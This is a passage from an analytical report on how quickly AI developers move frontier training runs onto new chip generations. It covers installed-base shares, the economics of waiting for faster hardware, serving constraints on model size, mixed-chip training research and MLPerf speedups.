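| Q4 2020 | 74% | 24% | 0% |
| Q2 2021 | 50% | 49% | 0% |
| Q4 2021 | 33% | 66% | 0% |
| Q4 2022 | 12% | 87% | 0% |
| Q4 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| Q2 2024 | 3% | 38% | 59% |
| Q4 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Volta and Ampere each fell below half about four years after launch, roughly when a typical chip trains its last frontier model.

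Most of the old chips stayed in service. Ampere's share fell from 62% to 21% during 2024 because companies were installing so many Hopper chips, but its total computing power fell by only about 7%.

Sales shifted to newer chips much faster than the installed base did. According to Epoch AI's sales estimates, NVIDIA sold about as many A100s as H100s in the first quarter of 2023. By the fourth quarter it was selling 28 H100s or H200s for every A100, but Ampere, the A100's generation, still supplied most of the computing power in service.

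These shares are rough. Epoch AI knew of clusters that accounted for only about 20% of NVIDIA's data center revenue, and assumed that the rest had the same mix of chips. Its sales estimates also imply only about half as many A100-class chips for 2022 and 2023 as its installed-base estimates, so Hopper may have taken over earlier than the table shows.

Even so, the shares are good enough to test whether a shortage of installed chips delayed the first frontier runs. A shortage can't have delayed the V100's first run, because Volta already made up 75% of NVIDIA's installed computing power in early 2018, and NVIDIA didn't train Megatron-LM until the summer of 2019. Ampere had reached 59% when NVIDIA began training Megatron-Turing NLG. Hopper was at only 17% when Inflection AI began training Inflection-2 in 2023, so by then a frontier run no longer required a large installed share.

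Blackwell seems to have spread at least as quickly as Hopper did. The think tank IFP estimated around the end of 2025 that Blackwell chips, first delivered a year earlier, provided almost twice as much installed computing power as Hopper chips. Sales had shifted even further toward Blackwell. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the B300, a later Blackwell chip, brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%.

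The largest clusters were slower to change. In December 2025, according to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper, including the top seven. That list may have been a little out of date, because the first building at Abilene already held about 50,000 GB200s, matching 126,000 H100s in peak performance. It still makes sense that big sites lag behind total sales, because they take a year or two to build and companies had planned many of them around Hopper.

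Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If growth continued at 2.5-fold a year and no chips were retired, 60% of installed computing power would always be less than a year old, and 84% less than two years old. A new generation that immediately took over all sales would make up half of the installed base after nine months. Hopper took 18 to 20 months from its first deliveries to reach half, because its production started small and NVIDIA kept selling A100s.

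Which chips a developer trains on depends less on the world's total stock than on what the developer has in one place. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. The 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra had the peak performance of about 250,000 H100s, less than 2% of that total.

### When it pays to wait for faster computers

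A developer might also be late to train on a new chip because it is waiting for a better one. The theory of such waiting is older than modern AI. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a half-joking paper, examines when an astronomer with a fixed budget should put off buying a computer. It assumes that the speed available for a given price doubles every 18 months.

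Suppose a calculation would take N months on today's computer. If the astronomer waits s months, the new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation finishes after

finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting longer increases the first term and reduces the second. The best wait is where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative with respect to s is zero:

1 − N × (ln 2 / 18) × 2^(−s/18) = 0

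Solving for s, and using 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26, gives

best wait = 26 × ln(N / 26)

For any N below 26 months the result is negative, so the astronomer should start at once. A longer calculation should wait until computers are fast enough to finish it in 26 months. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months today should wait a year and then run for 26 months, finishing about three months sooner than if it had started at once.

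Computing speed grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in those 26 months. A later physics text, *Simulations* (2012), repeated the argument with the same figure, 2.17 years, and warned that Moore's law is only an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI. They fixed the deadline instead of the amount of work. A developer has to finish by time T and chooses a start date S. It buys its chips at the start, when a dollar buys H(S) operations per unit of time, and H grows at a constant rate g. Each dollar therefore buys

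total compute = (T − S) × H(S)

A later start gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. The derivative with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

T − S = 1/g

The best run length is therefore 1/g. At that length, starting a day later gains as much from better hardware as it loses in training time. This matches the result in the astronomers' paper, since hardware improves by a factor of e in time 1/g.

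Sevilla and colleagues estimated that GPU price-performance grew at a rate of 0.281 a year, doubling every 2.46 years. That gives a best length of about 3.6 years. But a developer that waits also gets better training methods and perhaps a larger budget. Adding their growth rates to g makes the best run much shorter:

| What improves over time | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
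| Hardware and software | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budget | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

In a later update, Epoch AI assumed faster software progress (3x a year) and hardware price-performance growth of 1.35x a year. It estimated that the best length for a training run was 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The update left out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

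Frontier runs have usually taken one to four months, well below most of these limits, so a developer that wanted the most computing per dollar by a fixed date should have started earlier, on older chips. But Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and expected it to reach the limit around 2027.

The student's data from 2023 gave little sign that developers plan this way. If they were trading training time for better hardware, runs in the same year should be shorter on better chips. That pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they didn't think much about delaying a run for better chips, because large jumps in hardware are hard to forecast.

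### Waiting for one particular chip

Hardware improves in jumps as new chip generations arrive, whereas both models assume smooth improvement. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that discrete generations would change the best length for a training run by only a few months. But a few months matter for a three-month run, so the case of a single jump is worth working out.

Suppose a run takes D days on a developer's current chips, and the same number of chips that are r times as fast will be ready in W days. Starting now takes D days. Waiting takes W + D/r days. Waiting is faster only if

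W < D × (1 − 1/r)

A 90-day run should therefore wait at most 54 days for a chip that is 2.5 times as fast.

| Speedup (dense 16-bit peak) | Longest worthwhile wait, 90-day run | Longest worthwhile wait, 180-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (GB200 to Rubin) | 34 days | 68 days |
| 2.5 times (V100 to A100, or H100 to GB200) | 54 days | 108 days |
| 3.2 times (A100 to H100) | 62 days | 123 days |
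| Infinitely fast chip | 90 days | 180 days |

Delaying a 90-day training run by more than 90 days makes it finish later, however fast the new chip is. A chip 2.5 times as fast would finish the run in 36 days, so waiting for it saves time only if it becomes usable within 54 days. If new generations become usable every two years, a developer ready to start at a random moment has only about a 7% chance of being that close to the next one.

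The same formula works for a developer with a deadline. If the developer wants to do as much training as possible in the next nine months, T = 9 months replaces D, and it is worth waiting up to 5.4 months for a chip 2.5 times as fast. Developers that plan further ahead can therefore justify longer waits, but only if they have nothing useful to do with their old chips in the meantime.

Early in a chip's life, the number of chips usually matters more than their speed. The new cluster's speed relative to the old one, r, is the speedup of each chip multiplied by the ratio of new chips to old. In July 2025, xAI had 30,000 GB200s running alongside 200,000 other GPUs, presumably Hopper chips. At 2.5 times the speed of an H100, the GB200s had the peak performance of 75,000 H100s. A run on the new chips alone would have been less than half as fast as one on the old chips, so there was no reason to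 wait for them. A developer with 100,000 H100s needs more than 40,000 GB200s before the new cluster is faster, or about 56,000 if faults and spare trays reduce the real speedup to 1.8 times.

Deliberate waiting is an unlikely cause of the adoption lag. The first known frontier runs on the V100, A100, H100 and Blackwell began 11 to 24 months after each chip's first deliveries, much longer than the two months or so that it makes sense to wait. A developer that postpones a run also does so to use the new chip, which tends to make the chip's first frontier run happen sooner.

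Starting a run on old chips shortly before new ones are ready can lengthen the lag before the new chips reach frontier training, because the developer may be busy with that run for another three months. Developers also don't start frontier runs continuously. If each starts one a year, a given developer's next start is six months away on average when a new chip becomes usable. With five developers on independent schedules, the earliest start comes after about two months.

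Ordinary scheduling can delay one company's move to a new chip by half a year, but it should hardly delay the industry's first frontier run on that chip when several companies have it. Scheduling probably mattered more for the V100, and perhaps the A100, when few developers were attempting frontier-scale runs.

### What an old chip costs to keep using

Frontier developers already have a fleet of chips, unlike the developer in both waiting models, who starts with money but no chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that frontier developers usually own their training hardware or have private rental agreements for it. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so chips stay in its fleet for several years.

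For a developer that already owns H100s, the purchase price is a sunk cost. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) gives Microsoft's estimated electricity price as $100 per megawatt-hour. At that price, an H100, which draws 700 watts, uses about $610 of electricity a year, or perhaps twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling. Buying and installing a GB200 costs about $54,000. That may be better value for a company that has neither chip, but the developer with H100s is comparing a large new expense with a small continuing one.

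The cost of training on old chips includes both electricity and the value the developer gives up by not renting the chips out or using them for something else. The Colossus 1 cluster is probably being rented out. xAI built it, but Epoch AI now lists xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, as the owner and Anthropic as the user.

But that income falls as better chips arrive. Epoch AI assumes that GPU prices drop 30% a year, which roughly fits reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price after two years. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls faster, by 70 to 80% in two years. At that rate, a chip left idle for two months loses 10 to 13% of its value, which is another reason to use a cluster while waiting for the next one.

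Falling prices also weaken the finding that developers in the 2023 data got half as much computing per dollar as they could have. The student appears to have used one price for each chip model, regardless of the year of the run. If prices fall 30% a year, a chip that is 2.54 years old sells for about 40% of its original price. If the student's prices were close to launch prices, a developer that valued its old chips at their resale price lost nothing by training on them.

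Reusing chips also weakens the theory in the other direction, because it makes buying late less wasteful than the model implies. Sevilla and colleagues charge the whole purchase to one run, but a developer that buys new chips just before its deadline can still use them afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues point out that if developers could rent unlimited chips, the best plan would be to wait until the last moment and then train briefly on an enormous number of the newest ones. This incentive matters little for frontier runs, because nobody can rent 100,000 of the newest GPUs for a week.

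A shortage of power gives developers a better reason to replace old chips. The GB200's peak 16-bit performance per watt of chip power is about 1.5 times the H100's, which is 1.8 times the A100's. A developer that can't get more electricity could therefore get about 50% more computing power by replacing its H100s with GB200s. Developers that can still find power at a new site get more computing power by keeping their old chips and adding new ones there.

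Release dates matter too. An Epoch AI researcher has said that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it later. Waiting two months for faster chips may be worthwhile by the formula above but still a bad idea if a competitor is about to release a better model. Sevilla and colleagues reply that developers don't need to plan for the best run length, because when many companies start at different times, the one whose run happens to be closest to that length will produce the model with the most training compute. That is a reasonable defense of their upper limit on run length, but it doesn't help predict which chips a particular developer will use.

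### Models have to suit the chips that serve them

A developer also has to run the finished model for its users. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Vladimir Nesov, 2026) argues that this limits how large a flagship model can sensibly be. If most of the chips available for serving are old, a much larger model would be slow and expensive to use, even if the developer has enough new chips to train it.

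Memory limits how large a model a developer can serve quickly. A model produces text one token at a time, and when it serves many users at once, the chips have to read nearly all of its parameters at each step. Chips with very fast links to one another can share this work. An H100 server links eight GPUs this way, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while a GB200 rack links 72 GPUs with 14 terabytes, about 22 times as much. A developer can spread a larger model over several of these groups, but each token then has to pass through the groups in sequence, which takes longer.

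Nesov assumes that users should get up to 80 tokens per second. Developers can produce about three tokens in each pass through the model by guessing ahead and checking the guesses, so a pass may take 37.5 milliseconds. Reading all of a GB200's memory takes 24 milliseconds. If parameters fill half of the memory and data from users' conversations fills the rest, a pass through n racks takes

(n + 1) × 24 / 2 milliseconds

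because each rack has to read all its parameters but only one nth of the users' data. Two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so two is the limit. At four bits per parameter, two racks can hold a model of about 27 trillion parameters. The same calculation for the H100 allows two servers and only 1.3 trillion parameters.

Nesov compares these limits with the model size that would make the best use of each year's largest training clusters:

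| Year | Best size for the training compute (trillion parameters) | Largest size to serve (trillion parameters) | Serving chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 1.4 | 1.3 | H100 |
| 2024 | 4.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 | H200, H100 |
| 2025 | 7.2 | 27 | GB200 |
| 2026 | 10 | 20 to 27 | GB300, GB200 |
| 2027 | 30 | 83 | Rubin |

By this estimate, the mismatch was worst in 2024, when developers had enough compute to train models three to four times as large as they could serve at a reasonable speed. The calculation of the best model sizes assumes mixture-of-experts models that use an eighth of their parameters for each token, and developers don't publish the figures needed to check that.

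The 2025 row rests on the assumption that companies have installed enough of the new chips about a year after release. In late 2025, Nesov estimated that a system takes six to nine months to go from first deliveries to its first public cloud offering, and another 12 to 18 months to become plentiful enough to serve a large user base, or 18 to 27 months in total. The GB200 reached its first customers in late 2024, so by this estimate it could support flagship models only from mid-2026, and 2025 was another constrained year.

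The argument explains the delay in larger models better than the delay in training on new chips. A developer could use its first GB200s to train a model small enough to serve on H100s. The argument therefore accounts for the adoption lag only if developers also have a better use for the new chips than pretraining.

Developers probably keep training on older chips because the newest ones improve serving more than they improve arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Cognition's early results with Rubin fit this pattern, since its model's throughput rose far more than the chip's peak 16-bit speed. A developer with both generations therefore gets the most from them by serving users on the new chips and pretraining on the old ones.

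Reinforcement learning is closer to serving than to pretraining, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks, so it is likely to move to new chips earlier than pretraining. OpenAI probably pretrained GPT-5.2 on Hopper and used GB200s for later work, which would fit this pattern.

### How the 2026 models fit

Nesov predicted in late 2025 that OpenAI would probably have to keep GPT-5, a fairly small model, as its flagship until it had enough GB200 or GB300 racks in mid to late 2026. A larger model might come out sooner, but OpenAI would have to restrict it with high prices or usage limits.

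The timing roughly matched the 12 to 18 months that Nesov allowed for building up enough capacity. Oracle brought thousands of GB200s online in April 2025, 12 months before GPT-5.5 came out and 17 months before GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA says that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, runs on GB200 racks. By May, OpenAI's coding agent was running on both GB200s and GB300s, according to OpenAI's *How NVIDIA engineers and researchers build with Codex* (2026).

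Axios reported that Astra also reached only a limited set of organizations at first. OpenAI's reason was the model's hacking ability, although the limited release looks like the one Nesov expected. PC Gamer reported that wider access for subscribers was planned for soon afterwards. Such a quick expansion would be surprising if OpenAI had been very short of chips to serve the model.

The release dates also don't show that serving delayed the large models. OpenAI couldn't have trained Astra much earlier, since the second building at Abilene was not ready until December 2025. Training and serving both needed large numbers of working GB200 racks, so both became possible at about the same time. GPT-4.5 is better evidence that serving was the constraint. OpenAI released it before there were enough GB200 racks to serve it, and then used less compute for GPT-5's final training run. But a change in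 training methods could also explain the smaller run.

Nesov thought the largest 2026 models had probably been trained on 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, for a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That may be right for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model Nesov considered most likely to have used that much compute.

Nesov's estimate, made before Astra came out, was wrong about Astra's chips but probably close on its compute. At 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 GB200s would do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. OpenAI could have done the same run in the same time on about 250,000 H100s, if it had had that many in one place.

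## Why hardware gains reach the largest runs in steps

Over long periods, chips improve at a fairly steady rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's best data center GPU grew by 69% a year from 2007 to 2025. But developers get these gains in steps, because they tend to train their largest models on one kind of chip for a couple of years, then move to one 2.5 or 3 times as fast.

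### Where the steps come from

The height of each step depends on the gain between chip generations, because a chip's peak performance stays the same after launch. NVIDIA's 16-bit peak rose 2.5-fold from the V100 to the A100, 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100 and 2.5-fold from the H100 to the GB200, at intervals of 22 to 36 months. The H200, released between the H100 and GB200, has the same peak as the H100. An even larger jump came in 2016 and 2017, when NVIDIA added 16-bit circuits and then tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

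Developers also get their chips in large batches, often a building at a time. Each of the first two buildings at Abilene added about 50,000 GB200s. Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in use by October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025). Amazon planned to expand it to a million. Replacing chips a few racks at a time is hard because few older buildings can power and cool a GB200 rack.

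Frontier runs are also rare. The best-known run on each chip produced GPT-3 (V100), GPT-4 (A100), Grok 3 (Hopper) and GPT-6 Astra (Blackwell), which came out 34, 23 and 19 months apart. These models show only four chip speeds in more than six years, even if the world's stock of chips improved smoothly in between.

### Every chip waits for the slowest

Most large runs use synchronous training. Groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. At every step, each group works through its share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their results, update their copies and begin the next step together. Nobody can begin until the slowest group has finished, so

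time per step = the largest value of (share of work ÷ speed) among all the chips

If the work is split equally among the chips in a cluster, every chip is held to the speed of the slowest. Splitting the work in proportion to each chip's speed lets them all finish together, so the cluster's speed is the sum of the chips' speeds.

Suppose a developer with 10,000 H100s adds 10,000 A100s. An H100's peak 16-bit throughput is 989 TFLOP/s, and an A100's is 312 TFLOP/s. One EFLOP/s is a million TFLOP/s.

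| Chips used | Combined peak, EFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s alone | 9.9 |
| All 20,000, with equal shares | 6.2 |
| All 20,000, with shares in proportion to speed | 13.0 |

Doubling the number of chips by adding A100s makes the cluster 37% slower if every chip gets an equal share of the work, but 32% faster, before any losses to communication, if shares are proportional to each chip's speed. For that modest gain, the A100s would add about 57% to the chips' power consumption, and the developer could use them for something else, such as serving users or running small experiments.

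Giving every chip an equal share of the work can still help when the slower chips greatly outnumber the faster ones. If the new chip is r times as fast as the old one, adding old chips helps only when there are more than r − 1 of them for each new chip. For the H100 and A100, r − 1 is about 2.2, so adding A100s to 10,000 H100s would help only if there were more than about 21,700 of them. xAI had enough older chips in July 2025, with 200,000 older GPUs and 30,000 GB200s. Using the GB200s as if they were H100s would have raised peak performance 15% above that of the older GPUs alone, and dividing the work in proportion to chip speed would have raised it 38%.

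The largest runs speed up in steps because developers get new chips a building at a time and because a run normally keeps the chips it started with. Synchronous training alone would produce a flat stretch followed by a ramp. Suppose a developer replaced 5% of an A100 cluster with H100s every month and always gave every chip an equal share of the work. For the first six months, it would train fastest by using all the chips, with the H100s held to the A100s' pace, so its speed wouldn't change. After that, it would train faster on the H100s alone, and its speed would rise with each delivery.

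### Research on mixing chips

Dividing work among chips in proportion to their speed is harder than it looks, mainly because of memory. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers often arrange chips in a pipeline, where each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The obvious way to balance the work is to give faster chips more layers.

*Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) illustrates the dilemma with a pipeline of two A100s and two H800s, in which an H800 is twice as fast as an A100. It estimates that each A100 would waste two-thirds of its computing power and each H800 five-sixths if all four held the same number of layers. These figures overstate the waste caused by mixing chips, because they appear to assume that only one chip works at a time, in which case four identical chips would each waste three-quarters.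 Giving the H800s twice as many layers as the A100s lets all four chips take the same time but leaves much of the A100s' memory empty.

Faster chips can also run out of memory before they have enough work. In *ETH*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this on two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, one about 1.2 times as fast as the other but with the same amount of memory. With the best existing methods for dividing layers, the slowest chip took 1.27 to 1.34 times as long as the fastest on a 350-million-parameter model. On a 175-billion-parameter model, it took up to 1.92 times as long, leaving up to 32% of the computing power idle. When they removed the memory limit, the ratio stayed between 1.09 and 1.13 at every model size.

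Layers are also a coarse unit. If a chip holds five of them, moving one changes its work by 20%.

Yu and colleagues instead build several separate pipelines and give the faster ones more training examples per step. Each pipeline processes its examples in small portions, so a larger total takes more time but no more memory. Batches are also much easier to divide than layers because they have more pieces. DeepSeek-V3's batch had at least 251 examples for every layer in the model. In a controlled test, the ratio of slowest to fastest stayed between 1.09 and 1.17 with this method, but rose to 1.87 with division by layers as the mismatch between memory and speed grew.

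If H100s and A100s could be balanced equally well, the cluster of 20,000 would deliver at least 11.1 of its 13.0 EFLOP/s, or 12% more than the H100s alone. This estimate is optimistic because the speed gap is much wider here.

With this method, different pipelines may split the model differently, which slows the averaging of their results. Finding a good arrangement can also take longer than the training it is meant to speed up, so much of *ETH* is about shortening that search. The finished system trained up to twice as fast as earlier ones. *HARP* (2025), which automates similar planning, reports a gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the best earlier system, in tests that included A100s slowed down to imitate V100s. Both comparisons are with other ways of using mixed chips, so they don't show whether adding old chips is worth the effort for a developer with plenty of new ones.

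Google DeepMind has tried the more radical solution of letting groups of chips train without waiting for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) have each group train its own copy of the model. A separate program collects pieces of these copies, merges them and sends the result back while the groups carry on training. It can proceed with pieces from only one group, but it waits briefly for others if there is time and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text.

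The researchers tested this on eight groups, four with TPU v5p chips and four with TPU v6e (the text of the paper has v5e in one place). The slowest groups were already 18% behind the fastest, and they added another 10% of random variation.

| Method | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed with any one group | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
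| Proceed with one, but wait briefly for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Refusing to wait at all damaged the model, especially on images. A short wait removed the damage and kept the chips busy.

The model had only 2 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The groups were also close in speed, partly because the researchers gave them different numbers of chips to allow for differences in memory. A developer could do the same by matching each group of 1,000 H100s with a group of about 3,200 A100s. The researchers found that the method kept up with ordinary training as models grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters, but whether it works at frontier scale is an open question.

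According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), new hardware doesn't arrive everywhere at once, so a developer that can train across chip generations can start using it sooner. The paper also describes the conventional approach, which keeps identical chips in near-perfect synchronization, as highly effective for today's best models.

### Frontier models linked to more than one chip type

No developer has publicly described a frontier pretraining run that combined two chip generations. Several have named more than one type of chip, but each case has a simpler explanation than a mixed run.

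*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained its first Gemini models on TPU v4 and TPU v5e, depending on the model's size. The largest, Gemini Ultra, used only TPU v4s, spread over several data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 also trained across several data centers on one type of chip, in blocks of 8,960 TPU v5ps. Both runs were synchronous. Google has therefore joined distant sites in one run, but as far as is publicly known, it has not combined different chip generations in one.

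OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists H100s, H200s and GB200s as the basis of the company's large-scale training infrastructure. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so combining those two in one run would waste little computing power. The GB200s probably did only post-training, which would have made them easier to combine with the other chips, because in post-training one set of chips can generate attempts at tasks while another updates the model.

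Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs, according to its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*. That describes the company as a whole, and Anthropic could train a model on Trainium alone and serve it on all three. Combining chips from three makers in a single training run would be harder than combining two NVIDIA generations, because each maker has its own software and network.

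### Peak gains and measured gains

The size of a step depends on whether it is measured by chip specifications or by performance in actual training. The MLPerf benchmark allows a comparison of the two for the last three steps. All measured gains below are per GPU.

| Step | Gain in 16-bit peak | Measured gain in MLPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper to GB200 | 2.5× | 2.2× to 2.6× in June 2025; 3× in November 2025 |
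| GB200 to GB300 | none | 1.27× in November 2025; up to 1.6× in June 2026 |
| GB300 to Rubin | about 1.6× | 1.4× to 2× in November 2026 |

The most relevant test of the step from Hopper to Blackwell is Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA reported in June 2025 that 512 Hopper GPUs took 269 minutes and 512 Blackwell GPUs took 121, making Blackwell 2.2 times as fast. The speedup was larger on smaller tasks, at 2.5 times for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.6 times for training an image generator. Part of the fine-tuning speedup came from memory, because the whole model fit on one Blackwell GPU and the chips no longer had to exchange pieces of it. By November the speedup on Llama 3.1 405B had reached 3 times, and NVIDIA said the GB300 was more than 4 times as fast as Hopper.

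The GB300 is unusual because its advantage depends almost entirely on the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 4,500 TFLOP/s in 8-bit for the B300, the GB300's GPU, which is no faster than the B200. In 4-bit they list 14,000 TFLOP/s, about 1.6 times the B200's rate.

The benchmark results fit that pattern. The cloud company Lambda trained in 8-bit and finished a fine-tuning test 1.27 times as fast as the best GB200 entry from the previous round. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* attributes a factor of 1.13 to newer software and only 1.12 to the chip. NVIDIA used 4-bit training to get its gain of up to 1.6 times, and also credited the GB300's larger memory and higher power limit.

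Rubin's first results came out on November 16, 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the GB300 on seven tasks. Rubin was nearly twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3, taking 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03 on 1,024 GPUs. On the other six tasks it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, well below the 2.5-fold increase in peak 4-bit throughput. The software is young, and NVIDIA has reported faster unofficial reruns. Rubin's speedup in reinforcement learning was only 1.4 times, far less than the 3.8 times that Cognition measured against a GB200 system, so one customer's results may not carry over to other workloads.

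NVIDIA's largest entry in that round was a cluster of 10,240 GB300s. The company used this older chip even though the first Rubin racks had reached customers five months earlier.

A new number format can in principle add a step without a new chip. A developer that moved from A100s in 16-bit to H100s in 8-bit would see the peak rise 6.3-fold instead of 3.2-fold. Training speed rises less. At the utilization that Patel and Nishball measured on H100s in late 2024, 8-bit training was about 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit training. Lambda found that going from 8 to 4 bits on eight B200s saved even less, making a small Llama model train 13% faster on average. (Its table shows the longer time under 4-bit, probably because someone swapped the headings.)

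Developers also adopt a number format only once they trust it with an expensive model. The B200 supported 4-bit arithmetic from the start, but NVIDIA's main example of a large model pretrained that way, its own 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, dates from 2026. The gain from a new format can therefore arrive well after the chip's other gains, producing two smaller steps instead of one large one.

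### What smooths the staircase

Average chip speed across frontier developers rises more gradually than any single developer's, because developers switch at different times. When half of them have moved from A100s to H100s, the geometric mean chip speed at the frontier is 1.8 times the A100's, compared with 3.2 times for the H100 itself. The H100 overtook the A100 in use among notable models about a year after its first known frontier run, so an average over many models would spread the increase over a year or more, while the chip speed of the single largest run would still rise in one step.

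Different makers launch chips at different times, which spreads the steps out further. Google announced its seventh-generation TPU in April 2025 and its eighth, which has separate versions for training and inference, a year later, as Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026) reported. Those dates don't coincide with NVIDIA's launches.

Mid-generation chips have done little for pretraining so far. The H200 added memory but not peak speed. The GB300 is faster in 4-bit arithmetic, but its first large production cluster, with more than 4,600 GPUs at Microsoft, was for running OpenAI's finished models (Buck, *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*). As with new generations, developers often have a better use for the chips than pretraining.

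A developer with several sites can open them at different times and fill each with the newest chip, so its total capacity grows more steadily. Its largest run grows more steadily only if the developer can join the sites for a single run, and so far that has meant joining sites with the same chip. Google does this routinely, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that such runs spend more than 90% of their time on useful work.

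Adding chips in the middle of a run would smooth the steps more than anything else on this list. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by starting with four groups of TPUs and adding another twelve for half of the training work. The run took 62% as long as it would have with four groups throughout, which is almost exactly the theoretical best of 62.5% (half the work at normal speed and half at four times that speed). With conventional training, the same additions cut the time only to 80%, because the system had to stop and reconfigure. The model was again tiny, with 2 billion parameters. If the method works for large models, a developer could start a run on old chips and add new ones as each new building opened.

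### Whether yearly releases help

Counting the GB300, NVIDIA now has something new about once a year, instead of every two or three years. More frequent releases should make the steps smaller. If chips improve by a factor of 1.41 a year, which means doubling every two years, the effect is easy to calculate:

| Time between releases | Size of each step | Average speed compared with continuous improvement |
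|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4× | 84% |
| 2 years | 2.0× | 71% |
| 3 years | 2.8× | 60% |

The last column assumes that each chip is up to date when it comes out and that developers adopt it at once. On average, the chip in use is then half a release interval behind. Going from two-year to yearly releases would raise the average speed by 19%, even if chips improved no faster in the long run. A constant adoption lag would delay every step without changing its size. The rate of 1.41-fold a year is slightly low for NVIDIA, whose peak 16-bit performance grew 1.49-fold a year from the V100 to Rubin.

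Recent measurements roughly match the first row. The GB300 and Rubin each brought gains of 1.3 to 2 times, compared with 2.2 to 3 times for the GB200. But a developer gets these smaller steps only if it adopts every generation NVIDIA releases. One that skips every other yearly release still gets a twofold step every two years.

Google's record suggests that skipping a chip generation is normal. Gemini Ultra used the same TPU v4 as PaLM, and Gemini 2.5 used the v5p rather than the newer v6e. Google's engineers write that models tuned for a new TPU are ready as soon as it appears, because Google designs both. If so, something other than software must have kept Google from moving each flagship model to the newest chip.

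NVIDIA's customers have another reason to skip a chip generation. Blackwell became 42% faster between two MLPerf rounds in 2025 with no change of chip, as large a gain as a yearly chip release brings. A developer that has spent a year tuning its software for one chip could gain very little at first from a successor that is 1.4 times as fast, unless most of the tuning carries over. It would also need a new building for the new chips or have to clear out an old one.

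Yearly releases could still make the industry's steps smaller if developers skipped different generations. If half of them bought in even years and half in odd years, each developer's newest chips would become twice as fast every two years, but the fastest chip in frontier use would become 1.4 times as fast every year.

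## How the lag changes the hardware share of compute growth

Developers have made frontier runs larger mainly by using faster chips, using more of them and training for longer. The hardware share is the fraction of this growth, measured in logarithms, that comes from faster chips. It is about a quarter for frontier runs since 2018. A constant adoption lag does not affect the share, and changes in the lag from the V100 to Blackwell have shifted it by about two percentage points. The share depends much more on which years are included and on whether one counts chips or dollars.

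### Epoch AI's decomposition

Epoch AI estimated the three contributions from 63 frontier models published since 2018. For each factor, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the values over time to get its average growth rate.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
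| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | | 1.294 | |

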